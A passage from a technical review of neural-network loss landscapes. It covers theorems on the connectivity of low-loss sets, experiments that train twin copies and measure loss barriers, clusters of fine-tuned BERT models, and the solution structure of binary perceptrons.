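If the first hidden layer has at least 2N units, the low-loss set is connected at every loss threshold. N units with linearly independent outputs are enough to produce the next layer's inputs, so the other N can be switched off and given the target network's weights. Once both networks have the same first hidden layer, the first case provides the rest of the path between them. For ReLU, the same conclusion requires at least 2N units in every hidden layer.

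### One unit more than the number of examples

In *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2021) reduced the required width from 2N to N + 1 under the same assumptions on the activation and the later layers. Each hidden unit's outputs on the training set form a list of N numbers. Among N + 1 such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so the other units can take over that unit's contribution. This frees one unit at a time. The free unit is made a copy of a unit that must be changed and takes over its output, and the original can then be moved to its target weights. Repeating this for every unit makes the first layers of the two networks equal.

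In a two-layer network with N hidden units, the exact solutions may not form a connected set. Nguyen considers exact fits with at most N hidden units and assumes that the data include as many linearly independent target vectors as there are hidden units. The hidden units' outputs on the examples with these targets form a square matrix, which must have full rank at every exact solution. Swapping two units gives another exact solution but reverses the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path between the two solutions therefore passes through a point where the determinant is zero and the fit is not exact.

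For MNIST, the positive result requires 60,001 units in the first hidden layer. A network with only that hidden layer has about 47.7 million weights, or almost 800 for each training image. The negative result applies to MNIST only if the hidden layer has exactly ten units and those units could fit all 60,000 images exactly. The theorem allows at most ten units because ten classes give at most ten linearly independent target vectors, and fitting ten independent targets exactly takes at least ten units. Between 11 and 60,000 units, neither theorem determines whether the sublevel sets are connected.

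The positive result also does not apply to most of the image classifiers for which path searches have succeeded. These classifiers use ReLU, weight decay, and convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in the image. Some have enough units if each position is counted separately. Li, Ding and Sun (2020), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, note that the widest layer of a VGG network has about 3 million units, while the standard ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million images. But Nguyen's proof requires changing units one at a time, which is impossible when they share weights. Nguyen also left open whether greater depth could replace width when every layer has far fewer than N units.

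### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The theorems establish three properties of different strength. The strongest is that every sublevel set is connected. A weaker one is that there are no bad local valleys. Nguyen uses this term for a component of the set {θ : L(θ) < c} on which the loss stays some distance above its lowest possible value. Despite the name, such a component need not contain any minimizers.

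The weakest of the three is having no "sub-optimal basin", Sun and colleagues' term for a closed and bounded set that contains no global minimum and on which the loss is lower than just outside it. Li and colleagues call such a set a suboptimal set-wise strict local minimum.

Four losses that depend on a single weight separate the three properties:

| Shape of the loss | Every sublevel set connected | No bad valley | No suboptimal set-wise minimum |
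|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a flat terrace at height 1, then to 0, then rises | yes | yes | yes |
| Two wells, both with their bottom at 0 | no | yes | yes |
| A well with its bottom at 0, then a ridge, then an endless descent towards 1 | no | no | yes |
| Two wells, with their bottoms at 0 and 1 | no | no | no |

In the third row, the region beyond the ridge is a bad valley, but it contains no minimum because the loss keeps falling. In the first row, all three properties hold, but gradient descent can still stop on the terrace, where the gradient is zero. Every point inside the terrace is a local minimum that is not global, but the terrace is not a set-wise strict minimum because the loss is lower just past its edge.

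For fully connected networks, Li and colleagues proved the weakest property for any continuous activation, including ReLU, if the last hidden layer has at least N units. For many activations, the property holds because an arbitrarily small change in the weights makes that layer's outputs for the N examples linearly independent. Adjusting only the output weights then lowers the loss steadily to its global minimum. The property can fail with one unit fewer. For any N different one-dimensional inputs, there are N targets and a network with N − 1 hidden units for which the loss has a strict local minimum that is not global. Such an example cannot use ReLU, because every ReLU solution has a direction in which the loss stays constant.

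Even the strongest property does not guarantee that training succeeds. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* gives a function of two variables whose sublevel sets are connected. From some starting points, gradient flow on this function diverges to infinity while the loss approaches a value above the minimum. Gradient descent can also end at a saddle.

### How often a random start lands in a good convex region

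A connected sublevel set can still contain many regions in which the loss has a simple shape. Safran and Shamir's *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* divides the parameter space of a two-layer ReLU network into such regions. Within a region, each example activates the same hidden units, and each output weight keeps the same sign. For a given example, each ReLU therefore either passes its input unchanged throughout the region or outputs zero throughout it, so the loss is a convex function of the products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The region is therefore a basin in Safran and Shamir's sense, so all its local minima have the same loss.

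Safran and Shamir ask how likely a random start is to land in a region that contains a good solution. If the m training inputs are linearly independent and the network has n hidden units, the chance of landing in a region whose minimum is as low as the global one is at least

1 − m(3/4)ⁿ

Each example needs at least one unit that is active on it and whose output weight has the right sign. A random unit meets both conditions with probability ¼, so all n units fail on a given example with probability (3/4)ⁿ. For 100 examples, 33 units are enough for a 99% chance that every example has such a unit, compared with the 101 units that Nguyen's theorem requires for a connected landscape.

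Extra units also help with data designed to be difficult. On such data, a single unit can have exponentially many local minima, and its chance of starting in a good region can be exponentially small in the number of inputs. A network with 1,000 inputs and 43 hidden units starts in a good region with a probability of at least 99% on the same kind of data. For general data that a small network can fit exactly, the guarantee is much weaker, because the required width grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in the inputs. If the inputs form tight clusters, and there are no more clusters than input dimensions, a width that grows with the logarithm of the dimension is enough to reach a low loss.

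Safran and Shamir showed that, for networks of any depth, a random start has a higher loss than a network that always outputs zero, with a probability close to ½ or higher. They also proved that if a path from such a start to a better solution satisfies a mild condition, rescaling the last layer at each point turns it into a path along which the loss falls all the way.

The share of random starts in one of the convex regions is not the same as that region's low-loss share or attraction share. Most of the region may have a high loss, and Safran and Shamir point out that an optimizer may drift from one region into another.

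### Robust solutions need less width

In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) call a solution ε-dropout stable if, starting from any hidden layer, one can switch off at least half of the units in that layer and in each later hidden layer, rescale the rest, and raise the loss by no more than ε. Only one such choice of units has to exist. They prove that any two ε-dropout stable solutions of a ReLU network are connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε.

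The path first switches off half of the first network's units. It then builds the reduced version of the second network in the free half, transfers the output to it, moves its units to their proper positions, and switches the remaining units back on. The number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth.

A stronger condition, noise stability, gives paths of only ten segments. It requires that noise added to one layer has little effect on later layers. Up to logarithmic factors, the rise in loss along the path is then at most

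ε = βc d^(3/2) · max‖f(x)‖ / (√h · min μᵢμᵢ→)

Here d is the number of layers, h is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, β is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the output, c is the largest factor by which the activation shrinks a layer's signal, and max‖f(x)‖ is the length of the largest output. The cushion μᵢ measures how strongly layer i responds to real data, relative to the largest response that the size of its weights would allow, and μᵢ→ does the same for the following layers together. Large cushions mean that the network passes on real signals much better than random noise. With everything else fixed, making the network four times as wide halves ε.

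Kuditipudi and colleagues found that convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer were fairly dropout stable after training on MNIST without dropout. They also found noise-stable solutions in a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, and networks trained without dropout had similar cushions in all but the first few layers. Shevchenko and Mondelli extended this approach in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), building on the observation that stochastic gradient descent finds more dropout-stable solutions in wider networks.

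These theorems help explain why path searches succeed in networks far narrower than N, but they cover only robust solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that this restriction matters by constructing, for any width, a dataset that a ReLU network with two hidden units fits exactly but on which the global minima of a network of the given width are disconnected. This does not contradict Nguyen's theorems, in which the width is chosen after the data are fixed. Even robust solutions may lie in separate components at thresholds less than ε above their losses.

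### Counting components by symmetry

For some networks without activation functions, one can count the components of the solution set exactly. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) consider l layers of h-by-h weight matrices, with h inputs and h targets, each set linearly independent. At zero loss, every weight matrix must be invertible. The first l − 1 matrices can be any invertible ones, and the data then determine the last. Each free matrix has a positive or a negative determinant, so the solutions form 2^(l−1) components, or 512 for ten layers. For two layers and h = 1, the two components are the two branches of the two-weight network.

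The number of components doesn't depend on h because the hidden layers here are never wider than the input and output layers. One extra unit in each hidden layer would join all the components, by Freeman and Bruna's result for linear networks. With h training examples, adding that unit again takes the width from N to N + 1.

If h is at least 2, the components differ only in the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units in a layer flips the sign of a determinant, so every component contains a reordered copy of every solution. We therefore cannot determine which of two components contains the better solutions by comparing their volumes.

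A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, can reduce the number of components. Zhao and colleagues prove this for three layers with one weight each. With input and target both equal to 1, the solutions without a skip connection satisfy w₃w₂w₁ = 1. Any pair (w₁, w₂) with a nonzero product determines w₃, so the solutions form four components, one for each quadrant of the (w₁, w₂) plane. A skip connection around the first two layers changes the equation to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, which excludes only pairs with w₂w₁ = −1. These pairs form a hyperbola that divides the plane into three pieces, one between its branches and one beyond each branch. The solutions in all three pieces compute the same function, although the middle piece is not a mirror image of the outer two.

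Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss barrier on the straight line between two exact solutions in the same component can be arbitrarily high. This holds for any network whose last two layers are joined by an activation that allows rescaling, such as Leaky ReLU. If the weights are bounded, the barrier between rescaled copies of a solution is bounded too.

### What is left to compare in a single component

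When Nguyen's theorem holds, any two solutions lie in the same low-loss component at every loss threshold that both satisfy. This component is unbounded, and with Leaky ReLU its volume is infinite at any threshold above the lowest possible loss. Weighting parameter space by a distribution makes the volume finite, but it is still the same for both solutions, so it cannot be used to rank them.

Weight decay can make the component bounded without splitting it. In the earlier network with two linear hidden units, a penalty of ½λ(u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂²) with λ < 1 leaves a circle of minimizers, where u₁ = v₁, u₂ = v₂ and u₁² + u₂² = 1 − λ. The low-loss component around this circle has a finite volume, which again covers all the solutions together.

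Parts of a component still have their own attraction basins. Without weight decay, the exact solutions of the same network form one connected set, and the sharpness at each is u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂². If all four weights start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, gradient flow reaches solutions with sharpness below 4 from about 65% of starts. Redrawing the weights until the loss is very low gives weights near these solutions about 63% of the time.

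## Twin training runs started almost alike

Nobody can map a real network's basins of attraction the way physicists mapped those of the disks, because a real network has too many weights for the algebra that solved the two-weight network, and each starting point requires a full training run. Researchers can still test whether two nearby starting points lead to the same place. They copy a network before or during training, introduce a small difference between the copies, train both, and measure how far the loss or error rises along the straight line between their final weights.

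### Copies trained on different data orders

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps and then made two copies of each. Each copy finished training with its own random data order and image alterations. They measured the barrier between the trained copies as the highest error at 30 points on the line between their weights, minus the average error of the two copies. They counted a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier, and averaged their results over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

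When they copied the networks before any training, only the smallest one, LeNet on MNIST, passed this test. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Later copies passed:

| Network and data | Share of training after which copies have no barrier |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
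| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 had to be copied later to pass, and Inception-v3 did not pass at any copying time the team tried.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training every pair for the full length after the split, with the learning rate (step size) reset to its initial schedule. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network at the split, not on the training time left.

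The barrier also predicted whether pruned networks train well. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, returned the remaining ones to their values from an earlier step, and trained again. The sparsest pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when two copies of the pruned network had no barrier between them after training. For the larger networks, this required returning the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

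### One change under identical noise

Frankle and colleagues' copies see different data for the whole of their remaining training, so their experiment can't separate sensitivity to the starting point from the effect of the later noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the later noise differences. They fixed the data order, the image alterations and the order of the computer's arithmetic, which makes the training map a function of the starting weights alone. Their procedure has four steps:

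1. Train a network until step t and copy it.
2. Add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to step T on the same batches in the same order.
4. Compare the final weights θ and θ′.

For the comparison they mainly use the barrier in the training loss:

B(θ, θ′) = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ], with α between 0 and 1

The first term is the loss at a point on the line, and the other two give what the loss there would be if it changed linearly between the ends. The team evaluated 11 points on each line. As a check, they trained pairs without perturbation, and these ended with identical weights.

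The size σ of a perturbation is relative to the typical size of the initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1%. The perturbation's direction is either random or that of the gradient on one extra batch of data. A perturbation along the gradient amounts to one extra training step of adjustable length.

### How fast the sensitivity fades

The main experiments trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, reaching a test accuracy of about 89%. A perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights at this scale. Changing one weight in about a million by roughly a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size still reliably produced a barrier. This change is much smaller than the rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order. Two ordinary runs with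 the same random seed would therefore probably also end with a barrier between them, unless the user forces the hardware to compute in a fixed order.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when the team applied them after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through training. This was still during warm-up, the first 2% of training, when the learning rate gradually increases from a low value. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

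At the start, perturbations in both kinds of direction led to high barriers, though the networks tolerated random directions somewhat better. Later in training, the direction mattered more. A tolerance measured in random directions therefore doesn't show how close the edge of the basin is in the directions that training explores. It is also a poor basis for estimating the basin's volume, because in so many dimensions a small error in the radius produces a huge error in the volume.

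Kwok and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment with their own networks. A single perturbation as large as the noise of one training step caused lower barriers than different noise for the rest of training. The barriers from single perturbations are therefore a lower bound on how much ordinary runs diverge.

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance and the barrier between two copies grew more slowly than exponentially over training, and that the curves for different perturbation sizes nearly coincided. By the same linear approximation that gives the 2/η rule, a small difference between the copies grows along any direction where the curvature is above 2/η or below zero. With a constant growth rate λ, its length after t steps would be proportional to e^(λt), like small errors in a chaotic system, and a perturbation ten times as large would lead to a difference ten times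 as large. The linear approximation can't hold once the copies are far apart, and the team leaves open what drives their separation after that.

### Learning rate, width and other settings

Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the ResNet more stable, meaning that the same perturbations led to lower barriers. Switching to a ResNet-8, which is wider and shallower but has about as many weights, had the largest effect of the changes Kwok and colleagues tried. They changed width and depth together, so we can't tell which of the two matters. Combining the ResNet-8 with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but perturbations at the start of training still led to barriers.

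Training with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent reduced stability. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear. The paper's main text states that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay reduces it, but its appendix reports higher barriers for larger batches and slightly more stability with weight decay.

The sensitivity depends partly on the training procedure, since it changes with the warm-up and the optimizer. The loss as a function of the weights is the same whether the warm-up lasts for 2% or 20% of training. Kwok and colleagues did not compare their runs with gradient flow, so we can't infer from their results how thin the basins would be without finite steps. The optimizer itself may have separated some of the runs, as it did in the experiments with disks, where FIRE and L-BFGS took neighboring starts to different minima when accurate steepest descent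 took them to the same one.

### Pre-trained networks are usually more stable

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and perturbed it at various points during fine-tuning. They also ran the experiment with the two datasets swapped. When fine-tuning started from a network near the end of pre-training, perturbations of up to 1% led to barriers of at most 0.01. A network taken from the first 0.24% of pre-training was about as sensitive to perturbation as one trained from random weights. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

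The two copies fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 ended 39.4 apart in parameter space after the smallest perturbation, 0.001%, and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times as large. In both cases the barrier was 0.00 to two decimals. The copies had moved to different weights, but the loss stayed low along the straight line between them.

More pre-training does not always lower the barriers. The team fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps. On two of five language tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. Both tasks require deciding whether one text follows from or answers another. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, behaved similarly when fine-tuned on mathematical word problems. An image transformer with additional training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without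 it.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pre-training may overfit a model to its pre-training data and make it brittle. They cite the longest-trained BERT's lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because all the accuracies before fine-tuning were between 44% and 54% on tasks with two possible answers, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning, the longest-trained version was the most accurate of the three on both tasks, despite its higher barriers.

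### Which kind of basin the barrier detects

Kwok and colleagues define a loss basin as a linearly connected region of low loss, which this report calls a linear basin. Their experiment combines this with the idea of an attraction basin by testing whether a fixed training map carries two starting points into the same linear basin. The experiment does not use the low-loss component, because curved paths of low loss usually connect the copies even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

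If there is a barrier between two networks, no convex basin contains both, because on a convex stretch the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at the ends. A zero barrier doesn't prove that they share a basin, because the loss has to be low only on the line between the networks and could still be high just beside it. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a shared basin takes an extra assumption, which they adopt from earlier work.

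The assumption can also make "the same basin" inconsistent. Suppose we ignore barriers of up to 0.005 in the two-weight network and compare three exact solutions on the positive branch, with u equal to 1, 1.8 and 3.24. The first and second would share a basin, and so would the second and third, because the barrier between each pair is 0.004. But the first and third would not, because the barrier between them is 0.075. Any experiment needs some tolerance, so we can't simply sort networks into basins by comparing pairs. The star-shaped sets of solutions have the same problem even without a tolerance, because the center shares a linear basin with each of two tips that don't share one with each other.

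The procedure also gives little information about how many linear basins there are or how much of parameter space each one attracts. If nearly every perturbation at the start leads to a new linear basin, independent runs will almost never end in the same one, so we can't estimate any basin's share by counting repeats. That would work only if training led to few basins.

### What reordering the hidden units removes

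Some barriers arise only because two networks store the same hidden units in different orders. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between these two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Putting the second network's units back in order makes the two networks identical, which removes the barrier.

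In 2021, Entezari and colleagues hypothesized that this accounts for the barriers between separately trained networks in general. As Lubana and colleagues summarize it, any two solutions found by stochastic gradient descent would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering of units. Ainsworth and colleagues developed algorithms that look for such an ordering. Weight matching reorders the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's, and activation matching does the same for the units' outputs on data. One then measures the barrier between the first network and the reordered second one.

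Reordering the hidden units changes the count of minima but not their relative sizes. If we reorder the hidden units of the starting weights and train on the same data, the final weights are reordered in the same way. A random start is equally likely to have its units in any order, so all the reordered copies of a solution have equal attraction shares. Counting the copies as one minimum adds their shares.

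A matching algorithm may miss the best ordering of units, so the barrier measured after matching is only an upper limit on the smallest possible barrier. With more than two networks, matching A to B, B to C and C back to A may also fail to return the units to their original order. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, therefore presents an algorithm that aligns a collection of networks in one shared parameter space.

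In the twin runs, weight matching did not lower the barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had therefore learned different functions. They can't rule out that the algorithm missed a better ordering, but they consider this unlikely because weight matching lowers barriers at least somewhat between networks with unrelated starting weights. They also compared the outputs of each pair's last block of layers on the same images, a measurement that doesn't depend on the order of the units. The outputs differed more when the barrier was higher, which supports their argument.

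The result limits Entezari and colleagues' hypothesis only if the matching algorithm is good enough. Even if it isn't, the result rules out the simplest explanation of the divergence, which is that a tiny perturbation leads one copy to an easily recognized permutation of the other's solution.

### Fine-tuned language models in two linear basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found a case with few enough linear basins to count. They compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the data order and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

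The researchers measured the loss at 11 points on the line between each pair of models, using 512 validation examples. They used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line, instead of the ordinary barrier between its ends. If the loss at five points along the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises by that much between the second and fourth points. A clustering algorithm then grouped models with small gaps between them.

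The models fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. To find out how the groups differed, Juneja and colleagues tested them on sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only compares words will predict that it does.

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
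|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | accuracy on ordinary validation data | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | accuracy on misleading word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Question pairs | F1 score on ordinary validation data | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | F1 score on reordered questions | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality | correlation on ordinary validation data | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | correlation on unfamiliar phenomena | 0.537 | 0.576 |

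On MNLI, the two groups perform almost equally well on ordinary data but very differently on the misleading pairs, though even the better group gets most of those wrong. The smaller group treats sentences much like unordered sets of words, while the larger group takes some account of syntax.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. In the question-pair task, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the groups differ more clearly in their scores on ordinary data than in their scores on reordered questions. Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be the right description of the difference. In the grammaticality task, the smaller group contains only one of the 48 models.

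The clusters can belong to the same low-loss component. Curved paths of nearly constant loss joined models from the two MNLI groups, although models along these paths did poorly on the misleading sentences. Neuron matching within each attention head left the units in their original order, so permutations probably don't explain the barriers.

The smaller group contains 12 of the 100 runs, so its estimated attraction share is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%. This is the share of data orders and classification layers that lead to the group from one set of pre-trained weights, and another pre-trained model could give a different number. Juneja and colleagues did not measure the low-loss volume of either group, so we can't tell whether the larger group also occupies more of parameter space. They did measure how sharply the loss rises around each model, but this sharpness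 predicted accuracy on the misleading sentences much less well than group membership did.

They also followed the question-pair models during fine-tuning. Models near the middle of either group moved closer to its center as training continued, while some near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one. This suggests that the linear basins trap training runs, at least away from their edges.

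The number of groups depends on the model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pre-training, showed no clear groups, although its barriers were similar in size. Training BERT's classification layer alone before fine-tuning the rest greatly reduced the gaps. That first stage is a convex problem, so every run begins the second stage from nearly the same point. Grouping the models by distance in parameter space also predicted their behavior very well, so the straight-line barrier may not be the decisive property.

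### Weights that never come to rest

Under gradient flow, a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that converge to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, object that large networks often don't converge to a minimum. They trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and tracked the length of the gradient over the whole training set. The training loss leveled off, but the gradient stayed about as large as before. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the loss made no clear progress after about 50 passes through the data, and the gradient was still far from zero after 300. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient could reach zero, so the objection doesn't apply to every network.

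Zhang and colleagues found larger gradients at smaller learning rates. If the weights were only jittering around the bottom of a fixed bowl, smaller steps would bring them closer to the bottom and shrink the gradient. They also found greater sharpness at smaller learning rates, as one would expect if the weights move into steeper regions until the step size stops them.

In the two-weight network, the loss can stay constant even though the weights never reach a stationary point. At η = 0.5, they can jump endlessly between (√3, −√3) and (−√3, √3). The loss is 8 at both points, and the gradient has a length of about 9.8.

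Zhang and colleagues describe such behavior with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over weights that stays the same when every point takes one training step. In the example, it assigns probability ½ to each of the two points. They prove that under broad conditions, the distribution of the weights visited during training approaches such a measure, at least approximately. The average loss over a long stretch of training then stops changing even if the weights keep moving. The theorem doesn't determine how low that average is.

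One could define an attraction basin as all the starts that lead to the same invariant measure. However, *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) explains that a training procedure generally has infinitely many invariant measures, and that the long-run averages from two random starts need not agree. Some quantities computed from the network's outputs can still settle to the same distribution from different starts. Grouping runs by such quantities would define a basin by the network's behavior, as the misleading sentences do for BERT.

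The twin-run method does not require a stationary point. Both copies stop after T steps, and they count as the same outcome if the loss stays low on the line between them. The attraction basin therefore belongs to a region that the weights may still be moving through. The ResNet-50 copies that ended about 40 apart without a barrier count as the same outcome, but they would count as different outcomes if each final setting of the weights were its own minimum.

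The drawback is that the basin depends on the stopping time T as well as on the optimizer. Kwok and colleagues stopped their CIFAR-10 runs at a training loss of about 0.13, before full convergence, and the barriers between their copies grew throughout training. A pair could therefore pass the test at one stopping time and fail it at a later one.

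## Small networks whose solution sets can be sampled

Repeated training runs show where training ends, but not how unusual those endpoints are among all the weights that fit the data. About 12% of the BERT runs reached the smaller group, for example, but nobody knows what share of the low-loss weights that group contains. Finding out would require comparing the trained networks with typical solutions, meaning ones drawn uniformly at random from all solutions. Nobody can do this for a large network, but mathematicians and physicists have worked out what typical solutions look like in two small models.

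### A perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

A perceptron has no hidden units and simply adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In the binary perceptron, each of the n weights is either +1 or −1, and the m training examples consist of random numbers. The original, asymmetric version requires the sum for every example to be at least κ√n, where κ is a fixed number called the margin. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) introduced a version that is easier to analyze, in which every sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n. A solution is a setting of the weights that meets all m constraints, and the loss is the number of constraints violated.

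These weights can't change continuously, so "connected" needs a different definition. Two solutions are adjacent if they differ in a single weight. A cluster consists of a solution and all the others that can be reached from it by changing one weight at a time without violating a constraint along the way. It corresponds to a low-loss component at a threshold of zero, and its volume is the number of solutions in it.

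Let p be the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ. Each example in the symmetric model rules out a share 1 − p of all settings, so about 2ⁿpᵐ solutions remain. This number falls below 1 when the ratio α = m/n exceeds −log 2/log p, which is about 1.8 for κ = 1. With 10,000 weights, 10,000 examples, inputs of ±1 and κ = 1, every sum must lie in the range from −100 to 100, and about 10¹³⁸³ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible settings are solutions.

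### Almost every solution is isolated

Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that a typical solution of the symmetric model has no other solution near it. Reaching another one requires changing a fixed fraction of all the weights at once. This holds at every ratio α for which solutions exist. For κ = 1 and α = 1, their formula gives about 1.1%, or some 110 of the 10,000 weights in the example. The proof assumes that a certain function has only one critical point, which they checked by plotting the function.

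Solutions are isolated because they only just satisfy some of the constraints. In the example, about 141 of the 10,000 sums are exactly 100 or −100. Changing one weight moves every sum by 2, up or down with almost equal probability. The chance that all 141 sums stay within bounds is about 10⁻⁴², and there are only 10,000 weights to try. Changing more weights gives more combinations, but it also moves the sums further and so violates more constraints. There are enough combinations to offset this only when the number of changed weights is proportional to n.

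Abbe, Li and Sly proved the same result in the same year by a different route, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. Both proofs use a planted solution, meaning that one chooses the weights first and then draws only examples they satisfy. One can show fairly easily that a planted solution is isolated. Extending this to ordinary random examples requires knowing that the number of solutions is rarely far below its average. That is true of the symmetric model, but mathematicians expect it to be false of the asymmetric one, where isolation was a conjecture from 1989 until 2026.

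Gong and Li proved it for both models, at every margin and every ratio α, without using a planted solution. They let the number of examples vary randomly, which makes the numbers of examples of different kinds independent. Each additional example can only remove solutions, so it makes a given neighbor less likely to survive and makes each surviving solution a larger share of the total. Because these two effects are opposed, a standard inequality bounds the share of solutions with neighbors even if the total number of solutions is unknown. With high probability, at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have another solution nearby, for some constant c > 0.

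### The rare cluster that algorithms reach

In some similar problems, such as coloring a random graph, heuristic arguments suggest that search algorithms fail once many variables are frozen, meaning that each has the same value in every solution of a typical cluster. In the binary perceptron, all the weights of a typical solution are frozen, yet simple algorithms do find solutions when there are few enough examples. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved where one of them ends up. Their algorithm for the symmetric model works in rounds:

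1. Give most of the weights arbitrary values and compute the sum for each example.
2. Take a block of unused weights. For each weight, let every example vote for the sign that would bring its own sum closer to zero, and choose the sign with more votes. The votes are set up so that larger sums get a stronger push.
3. Repeat this with further blocks, letting only the examples with the largest sums vote. Fewer and fewer examples take part as the rounds go on.

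The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n². At low enough α, it finds a solution with high probability, and that solution belongs to a cluster wide enough to contain two solutions that differ in every weight. To prove that the cluster is this wide, Abbe and colleagues changed one of the arbitrary starting weights, ran the rest of the algorithm again, and built a chain of solutions between the two results. Repeating this for one starting weight after another extends the cluster across the whole space. In the asymmetric model, the corresponding cluster contains solutions that differ in nearly all weights.

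The wide cluster contains an exponentially small share of the solutions in the symmetric model. None of the cluster's solutions is isolated, so Gong and Li's theorem implies that the cluster is also rare in the asymmetric model.

Some solutions have neighbors because they satisfy every constraint by a margin. In the example with 10,000 weights, if all the sums lie between −90 and 90, one can change any five weights and still have a solution, because each change moves a sum by 2. About one in 10³³⁰ solutions meets this stricter condition (10¹⁰⁵³ of 10¹³⁸³). Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions to such a stricter problem lie in clusters whose width is proportional to n. In the symmetric model, clusters of this width exist at every α below the limit, but the algorithm is known to work only at very low α. For κ = 1, its first round of voting alone uses a fraction of about 26√α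 of the weights, so the algorithm can work only with fewer than 1.4 examples per 1,000 weights.

Other methods reach higher ratios. For the asymmetric perceptron with κ = 0, solutions exist up to a ratio of α ≈ 0.83. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and Roche's original voting algorithm provably works below 0.005, and that Li, Schramm and Zhou raised that limit to 0.1. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) notes that no efficient algorithm is known to work close to 0.83. Nobody knows whether algorithms stop working at the ratio where the wide cluster disappears, or whether there is only one wide cluster.

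### Why a count of solutions predicts the wrong endpoint

In the symmetric model, isolated solutions make up almost all of the low-loss set. Redrawing all the weights until they satisfy every constraint would therefore almost certainly produce an isolated solution. The voting algorithm almost certainly ends in the wide cluster, whatever the values of its first block of weights. Abbe and colleagues believe their methods could show that all the solutions found by such voting algorithms belong to one cluster when α is small enough. If so, that cluster has an attraction share close to 1 for these algorithms and a low-loss share close to 0.

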